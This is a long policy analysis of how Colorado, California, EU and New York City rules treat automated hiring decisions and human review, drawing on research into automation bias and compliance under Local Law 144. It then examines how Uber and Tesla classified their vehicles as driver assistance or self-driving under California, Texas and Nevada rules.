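In Colorado, human review is a remedy after an unfavorable decision, whereas in California it can exempt the whole process from the rules. Colorado's definition of meaningful review is also stricter. The reviewer needs training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and principal factors. She must consider available, relevant primary evidence, such as the application itself, and must not "default to the system output". This last requirement covers what she does when she and the software might disagree, whereas California's conditions cover what a reviewer knows, reads and is allowed to do. The manager with 297 agreements would find it hard to show that she meets Colorado's last requirement.

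A deployer must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is a large qualification to the right. A chain that rejected 290 applicants could argue that reviewing them all carefully would cost more than the original screening. The argument would be much weaker if 15 applicants asked for a review and each review took twenty minutes, or five hours in total.

Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 firms will normally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the act, assuming the department would need another 0.4 of a full-time post.

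### Summaries and chatbots

Colorado's act has two exclusions that matter to the supermarket. It excludes tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A separate provision excludes summarising by ADMT from the definition of a consequential decision, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

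A half-page summary that repeats an applicant's dates, job titles and qualifications should therefore be outside the law. Software that puts the best applicants at the top of the pile is ranking them, and software that describes someone as "a weak fit" is drawing an inference. The words "draft" and "route" are less clear. Sorting applications into "priority" and "other" folders is a classification, but a vendor might argue that its product only routes applications and drafts polite rejections for the second folder. That argument ought to fail because of the word "solely", though a court would have to look at what the folders do, not what they are called.

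The second exclusion is for software that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, answer questions, make recommendations or generate other content. The exclusion applies only if nobody contracts, advertises, markets, configures or intends the technology for use in a consequential decision, and if the technology has an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its content in one.

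A vendor can meet much of this by editing documents. Suppose it sells a conversational office assistant, and its website shows the assistant choosing the best ten of a hundred CVs. The vendor deletes the example, tells its sales staff to stop mentioning recruitment and adds a sentence to the usage policy. The code stays the same, so a supermarket manager can still paste in 300 applications, ask whom to invite and get the same ten names as before the edits.

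The act's definition of a consumer includes employees, so the vendor could argue that the office assistant communicates with a consumer, the manager.

The exclusion's first condition concerns what "a person" intends or configures, which on a natural reading includes the supermarket chain. Once the chain decides to use the assistant to choose applicants, the exclusion no longer covers that use, and the chain owes applicants a notice, an explanation and the chance of a review. The exclusion would also be lost if the vendor's staff set up a recruitment template for the chain, and a sentence in the usage policy would not restore it.

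These limits affect the vendor much less. A developer has to provide documentation only for uses it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for. If a customer screens applicants with the assistant in breach of the contract, the developer takes on no duty, even if it learns of that use. Under the section on discrimination claims, a developer is likewise liable only for uses it intended or promoted. A vendor can therefore pass most of its duties to its customer through careful drafting, as it can under the draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act.

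Applicants could then face a problem like OQ's. The chain would have to offer them details of the system and of the types and sources of data it used, but only to the extent that the developer had supplied this information, and a developer that has disclaimed the use does not have to supply any.

Colorado's 2024 act excluded chatbots subject to a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, but the exclusion stopped applying if the deployed software made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The 2026 act replaced that test of actual use with conditions about intention, marketing and policy.

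The supermarket's set-ups come out differently under the three laws. For the EU, the table covers Article 22 of the GDPR and not the AI Act:

| Set-up | EU | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summaries; manager reads and decides | Probably outside | Outside | Outside if the summary contains no influential inference |
| Scores; manager approves in two seconds | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
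| Scores; manager reads everything and often disagrees | Probably outside | Outside | Probably covered |
| Software rejects applicants by itself | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The three laws agree on the extremes and on the manager who approves a decision with a two-second click, but they differ on the manager who reviews it carefully. In California and the EU, her review takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions, which gives the chain a reason to employ her. Colorado's law applies however careful she is, so it doesn't create that incentive, but the attorney general doesn't have to establish how careful she was to show that the law applies.

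### Do reviewers correct the software?

California's approach assumes that a reviewer with knowledge, information and authority will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption in several settings, with mostly discouraging results.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. The candidates were equally well qualified apart from a few weak ones, and the researchers controlled which racial groups the system favoured. Participants who had no advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants chose its members up to 90% of the time. They could read the CVs and were free to disagree with the system, so formally they were close to meeting California's conditions. However,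 they were volunteers with no business at stake, and professional recruiters might be more careful.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 applications each and gave them AI advice of different quality. The recruiters with the better system spent less time and effort on the applications, followed its recommendations more often and judged less accurately than those with the weaker one. They had apparently learned that checking was seldom worthwhile. If the result holds generally, human review becomes a weaker safeguard as the software improves, and hiring software has improved a great deal since 2022.

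Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, had 554 online participants predict the behaviour of criminal defendants awaiting trial. People who saw an algorithm's forecast predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. Participants could not tell when the forecasts were reliable. The forecasts also pushed their estimates of risk up more for Black defendants than for white ones. A human reviewer can therefore add a bias that would not show up in tests of the software alone.

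*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was small but statistically clear, at 0.23 standard deviations, and came mainly from decision tasks. Combining the two helped when people were better than AI at the task and hurt when AI was better. The average includes reviewers who overrule good advice as well as those who accept bad advice, so simply telling a manager to disagree more often would not solve the problem.

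Unlike some other studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. They ran three experiments on personnel decisions in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made them aware of the danger.

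The most encouraging evidence that human reviewers can catch software errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports to investigate, and software gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault caused it to display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the software should have produced. Staff paid attention to the scores but were less likely to follow a wrong one, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had a basis for doubting a score that did not fit. This was not a randomised experiment, and staff still followed some wrong scores.

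The hotline case supports Colorado's requirement that a reviewer consider primary evidence, and it suggests that a trained person with an override button is not a sufficient safeguard. The order in which the reviewer sees the evidence and the AI's advice may also matter. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people AI advice on the nutritional content of meals. Some had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, wait for it or request it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who received it immediately with an explanation, but they still accepted some, and they liked the more demanding designs least.

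The supermarket could use the first of these designs by hiding each score until the manager had recorded her own view. It would then also have a record of how often the score changed her mind, which is the fact in dispute under all three laws. None of the laws requires this design, and a chain that bought the software to save time is unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

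## New York City's hiring law: employers who decide they are not covered

Businesses have until 2027 to comply with California's rules on automated decisions, so nobody yet knows how many will conclude that the rules don't cover them because they have a human reviewer. Employers in New York City have had to make a similar judgement since July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect. Researchers have since counted the employers that comply openly and interviewed the auditors employers hire, and the state has examined how the city enforces the law.

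The City Council passed the law in late 2021. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", a category that covers some of the software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The vendors that build the software have no duties under the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction.

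The audit compares how a tool treats people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation for software that gives scores. The auditor works out what share of each group scores above the median, then divides that share by the highest group's share. Suppose 150 women and 150 men apply to the supermarket, and 66 of the women and 84 of the men score above the median. The shares are 44% and 56%, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.44 / 0.56, or about 0.79. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

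Local Law 144 only requires the chain to publish that 0.79. But a rejected applicant's lawyer could then use the figure in a federal discrimination case, so publishing the audit may cost the chain far more than the auditor's fee.

### A score worth slightly less

The statute applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On an ordinary reading, that would include a score that a manager takes seriously. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the detailed rules and enforces the law, chose a narrower meaning. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the law applies only if the employer does one of these things:

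- relies on the software's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had led to.

Suppose the supermarket combines the software's score with marks for experience and weekend availability. At first the score counts for 40% of the total and the other two for 30% each, so the law applies. The chain then cuts the score's weight to 32% and raises the other two to 34% each.

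| | Software's score | Experience | Availability | Total at 40/30/30 | Total at 32/34/34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 90 | 70 | 100 | 87.0 | 86.6 |
| Applicant B | 60 | 75 | 100 | 76.5 | 78.7 |

The software's score now has the smallest weight of the three criteria, so the chain no longer needs an audit. Applicant A still wins easily because of that score. The applicants differ by 30 points on it, by only five on experience and not at all on availability.

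The employer could even have kept the old weights. If it merged experience and availability into one criterion called "suitability for the role", that criterion would count for 60% and the score for 40%. No applicant's total would change, but the score would no longer be the most heavily weighted criterion. The city might object that the merger is artificial, but the three-part rule doesn't say how finely an employer must divide its criteria. Many managers use no explicit weights, and whether the score outweighs the other criteria then depends largely on how the employer describes the process.

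The law applies to every stage at which an employer screens people out. If software rejects the bottom half of applications before a manager sees any, its output alone decides who is rejected at that stage. The law therefore still applies, however carefully the manager weighs the remaining applications.

It is also odd that the duty depends on the score's weight in the decision, because that weight doesn't affect what the auditor measures. The share of women who score above the median is the same whether the score counts for 40% of the decision or 32%. Groves and colleagues point out that two employers using the same model from the same vendor can therefore have different legal duties. A tool can also fall outside the law because of how it was built. The city's definition of machine learning excludes models whose weights people set by hand, even if they chose discriminatory ones on purpose.

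Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules, from January 2023. Civil society commenters, including some of the researchers, often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" criterion, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did.

### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked the students' findings, then wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed, and found two more audits this way.

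Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Eleven had posted both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample was not typical of the city's employers, since it consisted largely of organisations that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships. The researchers also drew it from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search, which would tend to raise the count.

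The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a visible audit may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it keeps private. Some employers may have posted the documents where no student could find them, and others may have sent the notice by email, which the students would not have seen because they didn't submit applications. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to.

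The researchers sent 387 survey requests, and 23 of the 26 employers that completed the survey reported that the law did not apply to them. This is the closest thing to a direct count of employers judging their own coverage, but the sample is small. It also doesn't separate employers that use no hiring software from those that had merged their criteria, since both would give the same answer.

One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers backing away from the software. These employers changed their hiring practices rather than relabelling their tools, but whether their applicants are better off depends on how fairly the managers choose among them.

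A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, for every audit published up to early November 2024, didn't find many more. It found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The researchers contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. That comparison overstates the gap, because such software can track applications without scoring applicants.

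### What auditors heard from their clients

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. One interviewee said the "first hurdle" was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. Another complained that the law was "too open for interpretation" about which systems it covered. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the definition blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for weakening it.

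The researchers conclude that the narrowed definition led most companies to consider their tools exempt. That is plausible, but interviews with auditors cannot establish it. Auditors mostly meet employers that are at least considering an audit, and they earn more if the law covers more employers. Their accounts of what happened after a client asked for help are more reliable.

Vendors often made compliance difficult. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor usually has the data, and auditors described non-disclosure agreements and long arguments over access. Employers may decide that the law doesn't cover them partly to avoid these disputes. Some vendors, however, published audits of their own products without being required to, presumably because a good result helps to sell software. These made up five of the first 19 audits that the researchers found.

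Wright and colleagues found at least one employer whose audit report began with a long disclaimer explaining why the employer believed the law did not cover its tool.

Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a system the law covered and then declined to post the audit. The published figures are consistent with this. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while auditors told the interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers do post some bad results, however. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

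### The state examines the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt summarise the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, a consulting firm that conducts bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main points.

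DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had a written procedure for such checks and could consult technical experts in another city office, but it had made little use of either.

Some published audits have faults that a technical expert would notice quickly. Gerchick and colleagues found reports in which the auditor had used a random number generator to invent the applicants' scores, so the results can't show how the tool treats real people.

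The gap between one and 17 is the best-known result of the state's review, but all 32 companies were on lists of published bias audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how poorly the city checked employers that said they were covered, but it included none that had decided they were not.

For employers that had posted nothing, DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and the complaints system hardly worked. When state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One operator told the auditor to complain to the employer.

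DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but so few complaints were getting through that it was unlikely to see any. A working telephone line would have been of limited help, because an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't send the notice that would tell applicants about the tool.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to start investigations itself. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office later found that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the city rarely tried it.

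### Relabelling, ignorance or weak enforcement?

Ignorance of the law explains some of the missing audits. The city did little to inform employers, and even people who have heard of the law misunderstand its test. Several employers told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, implying that this exempted them, but the law also covers a score that outweighs every other criterion. Columbia News Service made the same mistake in describing the law. The employers' statements could reflect confusion or a deliberate attempt to avoid the law.

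But employers that complied once must have known about the law, so ignorance can't explain why any of them stopped. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a successor from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool. Some of the other 12 may not have been due for renewal when the search ended, and some of the organisations may have stopped using the software.

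Weak enforcement is the best-supported explanation, and it explains the withheld audits particularly well. Wright and colleagues calculate that a full year of fines at the highest rate would total $547,500. A discrimination case could cost much more, and an employer that kept quiet was very unlikely to be fined. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025, and Timko and Schmidt report that such actions had been rare.

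The evidence for relabelling is weaker than the law's reputation suggests. The law's definition makes relabelling easy, industry fought to keep the wording that allows it, and 23 employers said they were exempt. But no published study has documented an employer lowering a score's weight, or rewriting the description of its hiring process, while continuing to reject the same people. Showing this would require the employer's settings from before and after July 2023 and a record of how many low-scoring applicants it went on to interview.

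Evidence from one vendor gives some reason to doubt employers' claims that they are exempt. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that screened people with pymetrics software between 2018 and 2022. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, and the software advised against 41.8% of them. The paper treats that advice as equivalent to rejection because nobody could read so many applications. Reading them at two minutes each would take 80 hours for a single position.

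If employers in New York still work this way, the software's output alone determines which applicants are rejected at the first stage, and the law covers those employers regardless of their written policies. The data is limited because it predates the law, comes from many countries and records the software's advice, not the employers' final decisions. Bommasani and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly every employer without a posted audit is exempt.

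Better enforcement would catch employers that reject applicants without reading their applications and those that hide their audits, but not a supermarket that really had cut the score's weight to 32%, because it would be complying with the rule. Wright and colleagues would close this gap by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer claims to use it. Colorado's new law partly closes it by covering scores that have more than a negligible influence.

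Under their proposal, employers would lose a reason to rely less on the software, a drawback they partly acknowledge. Even an employer that barely looked at the scores would need an audit. That burden seems acceptable because the city already lets employers that use the same tool pool their data for an audit, and the results describe the tool's scores regardless of how much weight each employer gives them.

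### New York in 2026

After the state's review, DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the city's technical experts, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could be especially useful because they might show investigators whether a manager ever sees the applicants below the cut-off.

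The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. In 2025 the department still described its general enforcement approach as "education-first". WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has received more money and staff.

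That advice concerns all of the department's work, of which hiring software is a small part. In its response to the Comptroller, the department declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Unless Levine reverses that decision, the interviews and demonstrations will mostly involve employers that have published an audit or been the subject of a complaint.

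Legislators are still mainly gathering information. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in employment decisions, affect employees. In September the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) called for more guardrails on AI. Neither changes the three-part rule, which DLA Piper still described as the test in January. Illinois has gone further. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the state's Human Rights Act have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January, whereas New York City's law only requires employers to publish the figures.

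## Driver assistance or self-driving: the cases of Uber and Tesla

Many driving laws separate driver assistance from self-driving using a standard that largely lets car makers choose which class their cars belong to, much as New York City employers decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers their software. In 2016 Uber told California that its experimental taxis weren't autonomous because a person had to watch them, and after a week the state took them off the road. Tesla has made much the same argument about its cars since 2020. California has accepted it, but has ruled that Tesla's advertising misled buyers.

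### The six levels

SAE International, an American association of engineers, publishes J3016, a standard that defines six levels of driving automation. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's bill analysis *SB 1315* (2026) notes that both federal and Californian regulators accept these definitions. ISO's levels of automation for AI systems in general follow a similar pattern.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
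|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly, ready to act |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and reaches a safe stop if it fails | Nothing, in those conditions |
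| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

The main legal division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without help, but its driver must still watch for hazards that the software misses. From Level 3 upward, the system monitors the road instead. A Level 2 car would be on the third step of the OECD's four-step scale of action autonomy because it acts unless a person stops it, but driving law treats it as assistance.

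That treatment assumes that drivers keep watching the road. In 2012 Google let employees use its experimental cars on the freeway part of their commute and told them to pay attention the whole time. Cameras showed some of them turning right round to look for a phone charger. In a Virginia Tech study, twelve drivers spent three hours on a test track in cars that steered and braked themselves. More than half watched part of a film that a passenger was playing, a quarter read, and on average they looked away from the road about a third of the time. They probably behaved worse on a closed track, with entertainment supplied, than they would have in traffic. Makers of Level 2 cars have since added cameras and steering-wheel sensors to check that drivers are paying attention, but the committee considers them insufficient.

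### A level states an intention

Under the April 2021 edition of J3016, the maker assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, so watching a car drive is not enough to establish its level. Two cars could have the same cameras, computers and software, and each cover 200 miles of motorway without a mistake, yet be at different levels. If one maker tells the driver to watch the road throughout, its car is Level 2. If the other lets the driver read a book and undertakes that the car will pull over safely if a sensor fails, its car is Level 4.

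Tests can still show that a maker has overstated what its car can do. If an engineer covered a camera on the second car and it swerved into the next lane, its Level 4 claim would be false. This kind of test doesn't work when a maker claims too low a level, because it can sell even a very capable car with an instruction that the driver keep watching the road. Under most driving laws, claiming a lower level also brings lighter duties.

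California's vehicle code, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1315* (2026), combines a test of capability with the SAE levels. Autonomous technology must be able to drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", and an autonomous vehicle must also meet the definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. A firm that tests one on public roads needs a permit, $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover, and a person in the driver's seat who monitors the car. Permit holders report their mileage and the occasions when that person had to take control. They logged more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

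### Uber in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that drove themselves, with an employee behind the wheel. Twenty companies already held California's $150 testing permit, but Uber had not applied for one. Anthony Levandowski, who ran its self-driving programme, argued that the rules covered only cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them. Uber's cars were not ready for that, so in his view they were no different from a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system.

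The wording gave his argument some support. California's definition did not yet mention SAE levels, and a prototype that needs constant monitoring arguably lacks the capability to drive without monitoring. But his reading would have left the testing rules with almost nothing to regulate. The rules required a person to monitor the car, so any firm that followed them could have claimed they did not apply to it.

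The DMV told Uber to stop on the first day, and the state's attorney general threatened to go to court, but Uber carried on. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, saying Uber had not had them marked as test vehicles, and Uber moved them to Arizona. It got a California permit the following March. The state had won by using its control over registrations, and no court ruled on Levandowski's argument.

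J3016 now contradicts him. Under the 2021 edition, a feature that its maker designs for Level 4 counts as Level 4 during testing, even if a test driver has to supervise it. California's code refers to that edition, so a firm that admits it is building a driverless taxi can no longer avoid the permit by citing its safety driver.

In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. California's permit would have required Uber to train its drivers and report how often they had to take over, which would have given outsiders some evidence of how well the cars drove. But the permit also relies on a human monitor, so it would not have guaranteed a more attentive driver.

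### Tesla's account to regulators and to buyers

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, changes lanes and stops at traffic lights. In late 2020, a Tesla lawyer wrote to the DMV that the company's feature for city streets was Level 2 and would stay at that level in its final release. According to the DMV's notes of a call in March 2021, Tesla's director of Autopilot software acknowledged that a tweet by chief executive Elon Musk did not match the engineering.

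Tesla's website gave buyers a different impression. From May 2021 it described a system designed to make journeys "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

The Level 2 label keeps nearly all of Tesla's driving in California out of the state's testing records. The company has reported 562 autonomous test miles there since 2016 and none since 2019, according to CBT News. A firm needs at least 50,000 miles to apply for driverless testing, according to Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026). Tesla's customers have used FSD on public roads for years, but the state's rules don't count those miles as tests.

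Whether the label is right depends on what Tesla intends. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that Musk's promises of cars that drive themselves show that the design is Level 4, which would make supervising owners the equivalent of Uber's test drivers. Tesla can reply that J3016 classifies features rather than ambitions, so a later driverless feature would get its own level. That reply is consistent with the standard, but it means a regulator can check little except the company's own account, and Tesla's accounts have varied. In 2024 its lawyers told a judge that "capability" in the product's name meant that the cars would drive themselves after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

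Tesla has used the same classification for its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area. In an early 2026 filing, it told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger transport, that it had no permits for autonomous rides. Every ride had a safety driver using a Level 2 system. The service runs on a charter-party permit, the kind that limousine companies hold. The commission treats the person in the driver's seat as the driver, whether or not she touches the wheel. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that a commission official confirmed that the reporting duties for autonomous vehicles did not apply to the service.

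Waymo, whose taxis have no driver, asked the commission to extend quarterly reporting to Level 2 ride services and to stop them from using words like "driverless" and "robotaxi". Tesla opposed both proposals, calling the reports burdensome and the wording limits "wholly unnecessary" (Electrek, 2025). As a competitor, Waymo would gain from stricter requirements for Tesla. But Tesla's own safety claim supports the case for reporting. In February, Tesla (2026) told the commission that a driver using FSD was seven times less likely to have an accident. The commission could test that figure properly only with data on crashes, mileage and road conditions.

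In earlier comments, Tesla said that customers accept its terms before booking a ride and receive a notice that the car uses a Level 2 system. This notice does not protect pedestrians in the car's path.

### The case over the names

California's DMV challenged Tesla's marketing but not the technology's classification as driver assistance. It alleged that the advertisements were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. This argument depended on Tesla's modest account of its technology being true.

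The DMV first accused Tesla of false advertising in July 2022, according to TimesLIVE (2024), although the department's own releases date the accusations to November 2023. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported that the company also claimed a right to free speech. At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers added that it had repeatedly told drivers to supervise the car. Judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case.

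In November 2025, after five days of hearings that July, an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. She found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were both misleading. She concluded that Tesla's naming followed an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

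On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it discontinued the Autopilot product in the United States, and it stopped using the word in its Californian marketing. The DMV announced on 17 February that neither suspension would take effect (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

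The added word "Supervised" matters because buyers can see their main duty in the product's name. The change was also a small one for Tesla, which kept the words "Full Self-Driving", lost no days of sales as a penalty and took on none of the duties of an autonomous vehicle maker.

In a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to set aside the finding, arguing that the DMV never proved consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. No ruling appears to be public. In a separate case, a federal appeals court on 16 October threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue Tesla as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The customers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers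 Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

### One company in three states

Tesla's ride service has a different legal status in each of three states:

| State | Classification | Permission | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Level 2 | Charter-party permit | A driver in every car |
| Texas | Level 4 | State authorisation, based on Tesla's own statements | 42 cars on the register in May |
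| Nevada | "Fully autonomous" | Approval for up to 5,000 cars in the first year | Conditions to meet before service starts |

Since 28 May 2026 Texas has required an authorisation for commercial vehicles that run without a human driver. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, applicants acknowledge a statement that the vehicle can, among other things, obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe condition if the system fails. The authorisation is free and doesn't expire. The department can restrict or revoke it if the vehicle has caused serious injury or is likely to.

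Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026) reports that Tesla declared its robotaxis Level 4 when the rule took effect. Its 42 cars were Model Ys, according to the Miami Herald. Tesla also sells that model to private buyers with Level 2 assistance. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) found that Waymo had 577 vehicles on the same register.

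Both of Tesla's labels could be correct. Level 4 requires a car to drive itself only in certain conditions, such as part of one city in good weather, and the cars in Texas may use different software and more remote staff. But Tesla also has a reason to choose each label. It avoids California's permits and reports by using Level 2, while in Texas it needs Level 4 to charge for rides without a driver. In its February filing in California, Tesla described its Austin service as "autonomous" since June 2025, when the service opened with an employee in the front passenger seat to watch the car. By Uber's reasoning in 2016, rides monitored this way were not autonomous.

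Nevada requires more before a service can begin. On 20 August, its transport authority approved applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari. Tesla may operate at most 5,000 cars. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists vehicle inspection documents, insurance and information about the customer app among the requirements. The companies also need permission to change the area or conditions in which their cars operate.

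On 28 April, California adopted rules that allow driverless heavy trucks on its roads and expand oversight of every class of autonomous vehicle, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The state still does not classify a Level 2 ride service as autonomous.

### Reporting crashes at either level

One remedy is to impose a duty that covers both driver assistance and self-driving systems. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving Level 2 assistance or a more automated system. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Handing control back to the driver just before impact therefore doesn't exempt a crash from reporting, and neither does calling the product driver assistance.

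The Californian committee cites 392 reported crashes involving Level 2 cars in 2022, six of them fatal. Tesla accounted for 273, or 70%, but that doesn't show that its system was the most dangerous. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they send crash data to the company automatically, while some other makers hear about a crash only if a customer complains. The order also doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

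The label still has some effect on crash reporting. Operators of automated vehicles have had to report many minor crashes that makers of Level 2 cars could leave out, and NHTSA relaxed the Level 2 reporting rules further in 2025. A maker that calls its system Level 2 therefore discloses less about minor crashes, which can be early signs of a fault.

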